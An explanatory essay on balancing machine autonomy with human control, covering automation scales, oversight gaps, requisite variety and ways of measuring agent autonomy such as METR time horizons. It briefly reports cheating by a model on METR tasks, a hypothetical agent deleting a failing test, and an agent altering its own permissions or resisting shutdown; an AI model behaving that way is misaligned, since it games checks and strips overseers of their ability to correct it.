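# Measuring and maintaining the balance between human control and machine autonomy

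## What do machine autonomy, human control and balance mean?

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. Human control is people's ability to set a system's goals and to reliably correct or stop it. Engineers have studied how to combine the two since at least the 1970s, when they were working on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The same problem has since come up with aircraft, weapons and cars. Today it comes up most often with AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

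Many researchers, companies and lawmakers hold that control has to keep pace as autonomy grows. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the European Union's AI Act, already requires oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's government agency IMDA, calls for meaningful human control but acknowledges that nobody can continuously watch every agent once an organisation runs many of them. This is why people talk about a balance. The idea is easy to agree with, partly because its terms are loose. "Autonomy" has several common meanings, and what one document calls "control" another may call "oversight".

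Suppose a company that sells payroll software uses a software agent to help fix the bugs its customers report. At first, the agent only proposes a fix for each report, which an engineer may use or ignore. Some months later, the company lets it write the fix and run the tests, but an engineer must approve the fix before it reaches customers. Finally, the agent writes, tests and releases fixes alone, and the engineers see a log. Many developers now work somewhere along this path, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studies how they do it.

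### Autonomy and capability

The payroll agent's autonomy rises at each step because the company lets it do more without asking, even though the model inside it could stay the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A model that does very well on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre model can have a lot of autonomy on a simple, well-defined job.

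A system's capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, whether or not anyone allows it to complete them alone. If the payroll company switches to a stronger model and keeps the approval step, the agent's capability increases but its autonomy doesn't change. Dropping the approval step while keeping the old model would give the agent more autonomy without making it any better at fixing bugs.

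A thermostat runs the heating while the house is empty, though it can do almost nothing else. Scharre (2015) uses this example in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, which is about military robots, and complains that people use "autonomy" for three different things: a machine's relation to its human controller, its complexity, and the kind of decision it takes over. Here, autonomy means only the relation to the controller. But Scharre is right that the word means little until someone names the task. A land mine and a toaster both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once activated, yet their risks are very different. A self-driving car chooses its path through traffic, while the passenger still chooses where to go.

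IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction, using the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. This agent has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. The payroll company can therefore adjust the two separately, by deciding whether the agent must ask before acting and whether it can access the live payroll database or only a test copy.

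Some definitions and evaluations of autonomy conflate it with capability. *Recital 12* of the AI Act describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement together with "capabilities to operate without human intervention". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. This is partly understandable, since a company will rarely remove the approval step for an agent that gets half its fixes wrong. But the distinction matters because autonomy does not simply come with capability, and someone has to decide how much of it to grant.

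### Ten levels of automation

The idea that autonomy comes in degrees owes much to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Their technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, covers how people remotely operate the manipulators and sensors of undersea vehicles. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the then-popular view that a system either was automated or was not, and never intended them as guidance for designers.

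The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person does everything. At level 2 it lays out all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The payroll agent begins at level 4, moves to level 5 when it writes fixes for approval, and reaches about level 7 when it ships them and leaves a log. The newer scales for AI agents are similar. Feng and colleagues' scale runs from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it.

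Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the ten levels have misled people, and he reports that Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously readers took them. Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to full automation implies that more automation always means less control. He proposes a separate axis for each. A lift automates nearly everything, yet its passengers rightly feel that they are operating it. An airbag is fully automated and leaves people no control because no one could react in time, so it has to be carefully designed and tested. His example of automation gone too far is MCAS, the flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and the pilots were not trained to override it.

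The idea of a balance depends on Shneiderman being right about this, because a single scale only lets us pick a point. The scale also combines things that can occur separately. At level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human, but a system can do one without the other. Suppose the payroll agent ships fixes without anyone's approval, but any engineer can undo a release within a minute. The agent has a good deal of autonomy, and the company still has a fair amount of control. The two axes show only that this combination is possible, and whether companies achieve it with real agents is an empirical question.

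### In the loop and on the loop

A cruder vocabulary is more common in policy. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much a person is involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both while supervised by an operator who can override it. In general, a person *in* the loop approves each action before it happens, a person *on* the loop watches and can step in, and people are *out of* the loop when nobody can step in.

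The payroll engineers are in the loop while they approve each fix. Once the agent releases fixes without their approval, they are on the loop if someone reads the log and can reverse a release. Otherwise, they are out of the loop, even if the company's policy document lists them as overseers.

Speed is a common reason for moving people from *in* the loop to *on* the loop. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under human supervision without waiting for a command, because some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond. A company faces a milder form of the same pressure when a software agent produces fixes faster than engineers can read them.

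"Human in the loop" also has more than one origin. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human's role is to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. The user of an AI agent can end up with all three roles. Official definitions may require still more. In the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, a human in the loop reviews the inputs as well as the outputs and makes the final decision, which involves much more than clicking "approve".

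A person can be part of a process, and even click "approve", without controlling anything. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgment. A definition of human control therefore needs to cover more than whether a person is present.

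### Control and oversight

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set and get goals. More fully, it is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody has control over travelling faster than light, because it is not attainable, or over the sunrise, because it comes whether or not anyone acts. A lottery winner was not in control of winning either, because she could not have done it reliably.

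On this account, being in control requires four things. First, the payroll company must be able to set its goals and change them later. Second, it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that someone or something notices a bad release, works out what to do and does it. Third, it needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Fourth, its lower-level goals must serve its higher-level ones. An agent that gets the tests to pass by deleting the one that exposed a bug fails this condition, because the software still has the bug.

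Chin and colleagues add that control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and at what level. For example, engineers might lose control of how the code works while the company still pays everyone correctly. They avoid speaking of control *over* a machine because people ultimately care about things like food and shelter, which they might keep without directly controlling any AI system. A narrower sense is more useful for judging a particular agent, so human control here means people's ability to set what a system pursues and to reliably correct or stop it. This keeps both parts of the definition, setting goals and reliably achieving them, and applies them to a specific system.

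This definition of human control is also stricter than some others. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from "indirect control", meaning how far people can trust the machine's performance. In the sense used here, an agent that nobody can stop is not under human control, even if it has never made a mistake and people's trust in it is well founded and very valuable.

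*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) criticises regulators and researchers for using "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and proposes distinguishing them mainly by timing. Control happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against them. An engineer's approval of a payroll fix before release would count as control, and a monthly audit of past fixes as oversight.

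Other writers merge oversight and control. Mitchell and colleagues count monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding as human oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act includes even the stop button in "human oversight".

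Manheim and Homewood are right that timing matters, since an audit next month cannot keep a wrong payslip from going out today. But their boundary is hard to apply in practice, as their own example of a factory shows. The same automated production line with a human inspector at the end can count as a machine plus separate oversight, or as one larger system with a human in its control loop. It is more useful to distinguish an ability from the work that sustains it. Control is the ability defined above. Oversight is the work of watching, understanding and correcting a system, whenever people do it, and it is how they exercise control. An engineer who reads every log entry but has no right to undo a release has little control, and a company that can easily undo releases but has nobody reading the logs has little more.

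### The oversight gap, and what balance means

Oversight takes work, so one can compare how much a system needs with how much it gets. Chan and colleagues do this for AI research as AI systems take over more of it, and their terms also apply in other settings. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs. It rises when the system makes more errors, when it works faster and produces more to check, and when each decision has greater consequences. *Oversight capacity* is how much oversight people and their tools can provide, which depends on expertise, hours and software. The *oversight gap* is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

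Achieved oversight can fall well short of capacity, because checking costs money and people skip it. In this invented example, oversight is measured roughly, in hours of careful review. While the payroll agent still needs approval, it writes 20 fixes a day, and each needs 15 minutes of careful review, so demand is 5 hours. The engineers have a capacity of 6 hours, which is more than enough, but they are busy and spend only 4. This leaves a gap of 1 hour between demand and achieved oversight.

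Now the company lets the agent release fixes on its own, and it releases 60 a day. If each still needs 15 minutes of attention, demand is 15 hours. The engineers still give 4 hours, so the gap has grown from 1 hour to 11. The company might close most of that gap with better tools, if automated checks could replace ten hours of reading. Or it might have good evidence that two thirds of the fixes are so routine that no one needs to read them. Then only 20 a day need attention, demand is back at 5 hours, and the gap is again 1 hour, even though the agent now does far more on its own.

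*Balance* here means that the oversight gap does not widen as autonomy grows, so whenever more autonomy raises the demand for oversight, the oversight that people achieve has to rise by at least as much. The hours people spend on oversight need not grow in proportion to what a machine does alone, because a more reliable agent needs less checking per fix and good tools let people check more in an hour. But someone does have to show that the routine fixes really are routine, which a company in a hurry will be tempted to assume. Real oversight is also much harder to measure than hours in an example, and Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics because no single one is enough.

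The definition is weak because it covers changes but not the starting point. Chan and colleagues deliberately make a similar choice, considering changes in demand but not its absolute level, because oversight costs money, slows work down, and people disagree about how much of it is worth having. A company that checked almost nothing when its agent only suggested fixes could keep its gap steady and count as balanced, but its customers would still have reason to worry about their payslips.

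## Why should human control grow when machine autonomy grows?

The usual argument for increasing human control along with machine autonomy is that people's workload grows but their attention does not. A more autonomous machine takes more actions that nobody reviews, behaves in more varied ways, and can do more damage with each decision. People therefore lose control without added measures such as better tools, more staff or tighter limits on what the machine may do.

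Most of this argument is right, but some of its premises are stronger than others. People also use it to support several demands, and it does not support all of them.

### The premises

The claim about unreviewed actions is nearly true by definition. If the payroll company drops its approval step, every fix an engineer used to approve now goes out unapproved. The agent will probably make more fixes too, since it no longer has to wait for anyone.

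Greater autonomy brings more varied behavior in agents with open-ended work and broad permissions, which are the ones that worry people, but not in every machine. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, contrasts agents with conventional automation. Automation follows fixed steps, so testers can list in advance what it will do. An agent picks its own steps, so the possibilities multiply. If it chooses among five actions at each of three steps, it can take 125 different routes, and with ten actions it can take 1,000. This variety comes from the choice of steps and tools rather than from running alone, since a thermostat can run alone all winter while only turning the heating on and off.

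The claim about stakes is the weakest. A company that hands over only trivial decisions might even lower the average stakes of its agent's decisions. But the harm a mistake can do before anyone notices it does tend to grow. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out that early errors carry over into later steps and that actions that look safe individually can cause harm in combination. An engineer checking each payroll fix could catch a wrong tax rule before release. Without that check, the error might reach thousands of payslips before anyone notices.

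Telukunta and colleagues assume that people have the attention to handle only a fixed range of situations. That is roughly true of one person, but a company can hire more people. Still, if a company tripled its engineers every time its agent's output tripled, it would lose most of the savings it hoped for.

*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) quotes a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. Usually we can't be that sure, so people need to be able to correct machines. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and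 people discovered that the alarm was false only when they compared separate warning systems.

Liu and Xu (2025) also argue in *Human-controllable AI* that if people give up control completely, it becomes unclear who should be held responsible for what the system does.

### Three meanings of "matched"

"Control should match autonomy" can mean at least three things. On what I'll call the effort reading, people must put more work into oversight as the machine does more alone. On the power reading, people may work less, but they must remain as able to stop and correct the machine as before. On the permission reading, the machine may not get more autonomy until someone has shown that people can control it at the new level.

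The payroll company could satisfy one of these and fail another. If its engineers spend twice as long on the log but can't undo a release, they make the effort but lack the power. With a reliable alarm and a working undo button, they may keep the power while reading almost nothing on a normal day. If the company adds the undo button a month after letting the agent release fixes on its own, it breaks the permission rule even if nothing goes wrong in that month.

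The workload argument supports balance as defined earlier, with achieved oversight keeping up with demand. People often use it to support the effort reading, but it does so only while the agent's error rate and the engineers' tools stay the same. If most fixes are routine, the engineers' hours can stay flat. Wiener's point supports the power reading because it concerns whether people *can* interfere, even if they rarely do.

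The permission reading also requires the premise that people could not repair the damage or regain control afterwards. This is very plausible for missiles but much less so for an agent working on a test copy of a database. Liu and Xu nevertheless make "human controllability as a prerequisite" a general requirement for future AI systems. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall in oversight as a bar to deployment, like an unmet load requirement in a physical structure. Under both proposals, someone must still show that control is good enough, which is the hard part.

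Liu and Xu also suggest matching control to risk. An AI system could decide alone on low-risk work such as data entry, and propose decisions under human supervision in content moderation. In surgery, it would only support a human who decides. This is sensible because the demand for oversight depends partly on the stakes, but it limits autonomy in high-stakes work rather than increasing human control to match greater autonomy.

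### Requisite variety

The workload argument has a more formal version in cybernetics. Under Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require.

If a bad payroll release can cause six kinds of fault, and each needs its own remedy, engineers with only three remedies can fix at most three kinds, however carefully they read the log. More generally, if there are D kinds of disturbance and R responses, and no response turns two different disturbances into the same result, there must be at least D/R different results. If correct payslips are the only acceptable result, R must be at least D.

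A system must also be able to use its responses when they are needed. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system, which must be powerful enough for a blizzard but must also measure the temperature often enough. More power won't help if it measures only once a year. They distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do in operation, its effective variety, and apply Ashby's law to the second. An engineer who has all six remedies but opens the log once a month has very little effective variety, despite having plenty of intrinsic variety.

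Telukunta and colleagues extend the law to teams of people and agents:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

G is an amplification factor for the help that people get from tools such as automated triage, summaries, and filters that pass on only the exceptions. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. If the agents create 40 situations on payday that call for different decisions, and unaided engineers can handle 8, then G must be at least 5.

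Overseeing agents gets disproportionately harder as their number grows, because agents can interfere with each other. Ten agents sharing a database form 45 pairs that could interfere, and twenty form 190. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the better a company gets at automating the launch of new agents, the sooner it will have more agents than its overseers can supervise.

Ashby's law is a theorem wherever its assumption holds, but with software the assumption often fails because a single remedy can fix many different faults. Undoing a release, for example, reverses a wrong tax rate, a broken overtime rule and bugs that nobody has thought of. People therefore have to match only the variety of responses that an agent's behaviour calls for, which may be far smaller than the variety of the behaviour itself. They usually need more than one response, though, because undoing a release will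 not recover wages paid into a stranger's account or make leaked salaries secret again.

The version with the amplification factor is closer to an analogy than to a falsifiable design condition, which is how Telukunta and colleagues present it. The numbers depend on how finely someone divides up the situations. Two tax errors, for example, could count as one situation or two. G is also hard to determine, because a tool that sorts 40 situations into 8 groups helps only if everything in a group needs the same response. If a summary lists both a harmless rounding change and a missing pension contribution as "calculation update", the engineers have less to read but also less control.

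They also state the condition in information terms, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O). H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, which measures how unpredictable it is. H(O) is the same measure for the oversight system, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once we know what the oversight system is doing. But this inequality is true of any two discrete variables. It would hold even if the engineers chose their responses at random, so it can't be used to test whether oversight is adequate.

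Requisite variety is still useful because it explains why extra effort alone can fail. Besides better tools, it suggests responses that cover many faults at once and permissions narrow enough that fewer kinds of fault can occur.

### Does every gain in autonomy remove control?

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) write, "The more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control." They describe five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and people control everything. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code, and they list only the system as being in control. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *AI Must not be Fully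 Autonomous*. They define fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight, so it could hardly be under human control.

Shneiderman holds that a system can have high automation and high human control together. Part of his disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues is about words. They look at who makes each decision, and any decision the machine makes is one a person doesn't make. Shneiderman looks at whether people get what they want and can step in when they don't. Nyholm's account of control includes whether a thing follows one's wishes, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. More machine autonomy can reduce one of these without affecting the others.

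Shneiderman's *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) gives the example of a digital camera. The user chooses the composition, the zoom and the moment, while the software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct it. The user no longer sets the aperture but has more control over the picture, so counting the user's decisions would wrongly show a loss of control.

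But the camera is an easy case, because it takes a photo when someone presses the button, and that person sees the result at once. It is highly automated but not very autonomous. Shneiderman's Mars rovers are a better test, because they steer around obstacles and point their own antennas while controllers on Earth handle equipment failures and choose where the rovers explore. He calls this a difference in the *time frame* of control, with the machine in control from moment to moment and people in control over longer periods.

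Mitchell and colleagues are right about the moment an airbag deploys, because nobody could react in time. People can still monitor how airbags perform across many cars and change later models. This control is real but comes too late for a driver whose airbag has just misfired. The power reading therefore needs a time frame, or it would rule out airbags.

The one-minute undo described earlier preserves much of the company's control over the payroll agent, except when a release triggers payments that nobody can reverse. The agent writes and runs code, as systems at the fifth level do, but Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy also requires that the code go "beyond predefined constraints". They say that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits, and they call for reliable ways to override agents. The most important question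 for the payroll company is therefore whether the agent can change the limits placed on it, including its own permissions and the undo button. If it can, the engineers' control depends on the agent leaving those limits alone.

Autonomy and control trade off in any single decision, but not necessarily across the whole system. Shneiderman is right that good design can preserve both, but his examples don't show that this will be easy for agents whose work is fast, hard to follow and sometimes irreversible.

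### Reliable machines and harmful oversight

One might object that reliable machines need less oversight. Shneiderman himself says that proven designs can run with less human supervision. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly and needed decades of refinement before they generally did better than drivers.

This is a good objection to the effort reading, but reliability has to improve quickly to offset higher volume. If the payroll agent ships 20 fixes a day and 5% are faulty, customers get one faulty fix a day. If it ships 60 a day and only 2% are faulty, they get 1.2, so there is slightly more to catch even though the agent has become much more reliable.

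Reliability can also disappear when conditions change. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks successfully at first, but the success did not last and Google eventually withdrew it. In Shneiderman's account, its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society. A good record justifies checking a system less often, but not removing people's ability to step in. Drivers of automatic cars, for example, can still take over on steep hills and icy roads.

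Another objection is that oversight takes time and can make things worse. The payroll engineers can do no other work during the four hours they spend reading fixes. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that autonomy reduces human control or oversight, but they point out that a driverless car must sometimes avoid an accident faster than it could consult anyone. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a passenger on a highway tells a self-driving car to stop, and the car obeys at once, causing a major crash. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, follows Shneiderman in treating over-control and over-automation as separate sources of risk.

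The car example shows that instant obedience is a poor form of control. A car that pulled over at the first safe place would also stop when told to, and it would serve the passenger's purposes much better. Similarly, Shneiderman describes a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medicine by squeezing a trigger. To prevent overdoses, the pump blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and limits the total over a few hours. These limits restrict the patient, but they are also a form of human control, which designers and doctors exercise in advance.

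More control for one group of people can mean less for another, and aiming for "more human control" does not settle which group should have it. Shneiderman asks, for example, whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. This would save many lives but would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

If more human control means more effort spent checking machines, the cost objection holds whenever an hour of checking costs more than the harm it prevents. The objection is weaker if more control means more power to intervene, because an undo button that people rarely press can be fairly cheap to maintain, although someone has to test it. Having the button also doesn't ensure that people will notice in time that they should press it.

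### When control itself is the problem

Nyholm questions the assumption that control over AI is always good. He argues that the value of control in human life depends on who is controlling whom or what. Self-control is often good in itself, while controlling another person is usually bad in itself. If a robot were a person, or even just represented one, losing control of it could be dangerous, but keeping complete control would be wrong or would symbolise something wrong.

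Nyholm doubts that robots will become full moral persons, so he worries mainly about the symbolism of controlling them. He advises people not to make humanlike robots without a strong reason, or else to control them in a way that acknowledges how distasteful it would be to control a human being. But his argument favours control when AI works as an extension of people's own agency. A company that keeps its payroll agent under control exercises a kind of organisational self-control, which he thinks may be good in itself.

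According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. This makes the dilemma much weaker, because hardly anyone needs complete control. People also commonly have considerable control over one another, and this is often acceptable. An employer, for example, may require staff to follow safety rules but may not choose their religion. The reply would be less reassuring if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, because an AI system, unlike an employee, cannot resign. But the power to correct a payroll agent or stop it from releasing fixes is well within the limited control that Vacek defends.

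Chai and Railton worry, more practically, that the people in control may be malicious. An AI system that did whatever such people wanted would not make the world safer. They compare AI agents to children, who at around three or four begin to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair. In their view, control should include an agent's self-control, guided by ethical principles. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, because AI agents lack the social instincts that evolution gave humans, and people understand these agents much less well than they understand each other.

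An agent with good principles would make fewer harmful mistakes and so need less oversight. But its self-control is not human control, because it gives people no way to correct the agent if its principles are wrong or it misapplies them. The reasons for letting an agent refuse bad orders also do not justify letting it resist a shutdown. If a manager tells the payroll agent to underpay some staff, the agent can refuse, and the company can still switch it off.

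## How is machine autonomy measured?

People measure machine autonomy by rating an agent's design on a scale, by testing what its model can do alone, or by recording how much users leave to it in practice. These methods can give very different results for the same agent.

### Scales

Feng and colleagues rate an agent on a five-level scale according to the role it leaves to its user. Their example is an agent that researches and writes a report, with the same model, tools and user request at every level. The same levels could apply to the payroll agent.

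At level 1 the user is an *operator*. The engineer plans the work and fixes the bug, and the agent suggests a line of code or summarises a bug report when asked. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent might write the tests while the engineer rewrites an overtime rule, and the engineer can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, such as which of two readings of a tax rule the customer expects. The engineer can comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for something consequential, such as releasing a fix. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

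An agent that needs approval for every release is at about level 4 on one five-level scale but at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, so readers need to know which scale was used to interpret a level.

Feng and colleagues' levels describe the role that designers intended for the user, and they propose using these levels in certificates that cap an agent's autonomy. An engineer who approves 60 fixes without reading any still counts as an approver. The user can also be another AI agent, so if the payroll agent had to get a second agent's approval for every fix, it would stay at level 4 with no person involved. Under the definition of autonomy used here, which concerns *human* involvement, the two agents together would be highly autonomous.

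Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate an agent separately on four dimensions, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists as autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect), goal complexity and generality. Together, the ratings form an "agentic profile". The payroll agent that releases its own fixes would rate high on autonomy and fairly high on efficacy, but low on generality because it only works on payroll software. Moving it to a test copy of the database would lower only its efficacy, which a single scale could easily miss. But a profile doesn't show which of two agents needs more watching when one is more autonomous and the other can do more damage.

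### Reading the code

Placing an agent on any scale requires knowing how it works. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn this without running the agent, by reading its orchestration code, the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tools and determines when it stops. Reading code costs less than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent does something harmful during one.

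They give each agent a lower, middle or higher autonomy score on five attributes:

- *Actions*: the agent can only converse, can use a fixed set of tools, or can run any code.
- *Environment*: the agent works under limits on things like internet access and memory, works in a container that shields the host machine, or has open access to both the internet and that machine.
- *Orchestration*: the developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, lets it vary up to some limit, or leaves it open-ended.
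- *Human-in-the-loop*: the agent always consults a person, consults one only about when to stop, or never does.
- *Observability*: users get dashboards or explanations, there are only logs, or there are no logs.

Some signs of an agent's autonomy are easy to find. AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, has a setting for human input with three values: always, terminate and never. Researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for human-in-the-loop, which means their agents never consult the user. All ten kept logs.

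The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

Human involvement is also harder to judge than a three-way setting suggests. An agent may chat with the user while it runs many sub-agents that never consult anyone. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval. The code can't show whether the payroll engineers read what they approve.

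Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but want to observe how users and agents interact. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches the target. The least user involvement it needs determines its autonomy level.

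This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much supervision it has. Suppose the payroll company lets a weak agent release fixes alone, and the agent gets most of them wrong. It would fail the unassisted round and receive a low autonomy level, even though nobody is supervising it. Feng and colleagues wanted to separate autonomy from capability, but their test still partly measures capability.

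### Time horizons

The best-known capability test in discussions of autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the tasks take humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that are self-contained and that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, and reviewers check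 suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and k equal to 1 would succeed on about 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour, and its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. So a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be left alone to do four hours' worth of work. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the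 rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative.

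METR's newer horizon estimates are very uncertain because it has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, it was still warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model evaluated with METR's standard setup. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

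METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), part of this update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks but that models are weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 did better than those from a year earlier.

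Outside analysts trust the trend in time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of five hours could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

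Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI was nearly constant across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

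Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would measure capability, not autonomy. It describes the difficulty of tasks that a model could complete in a test, where mistakes have no real consequences. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. The payroll company could change the model's autonomy by adding or removing its approval step, and the model's time horizon would stay the same. Other measures of capability, such as perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, don't measure autonomy either.

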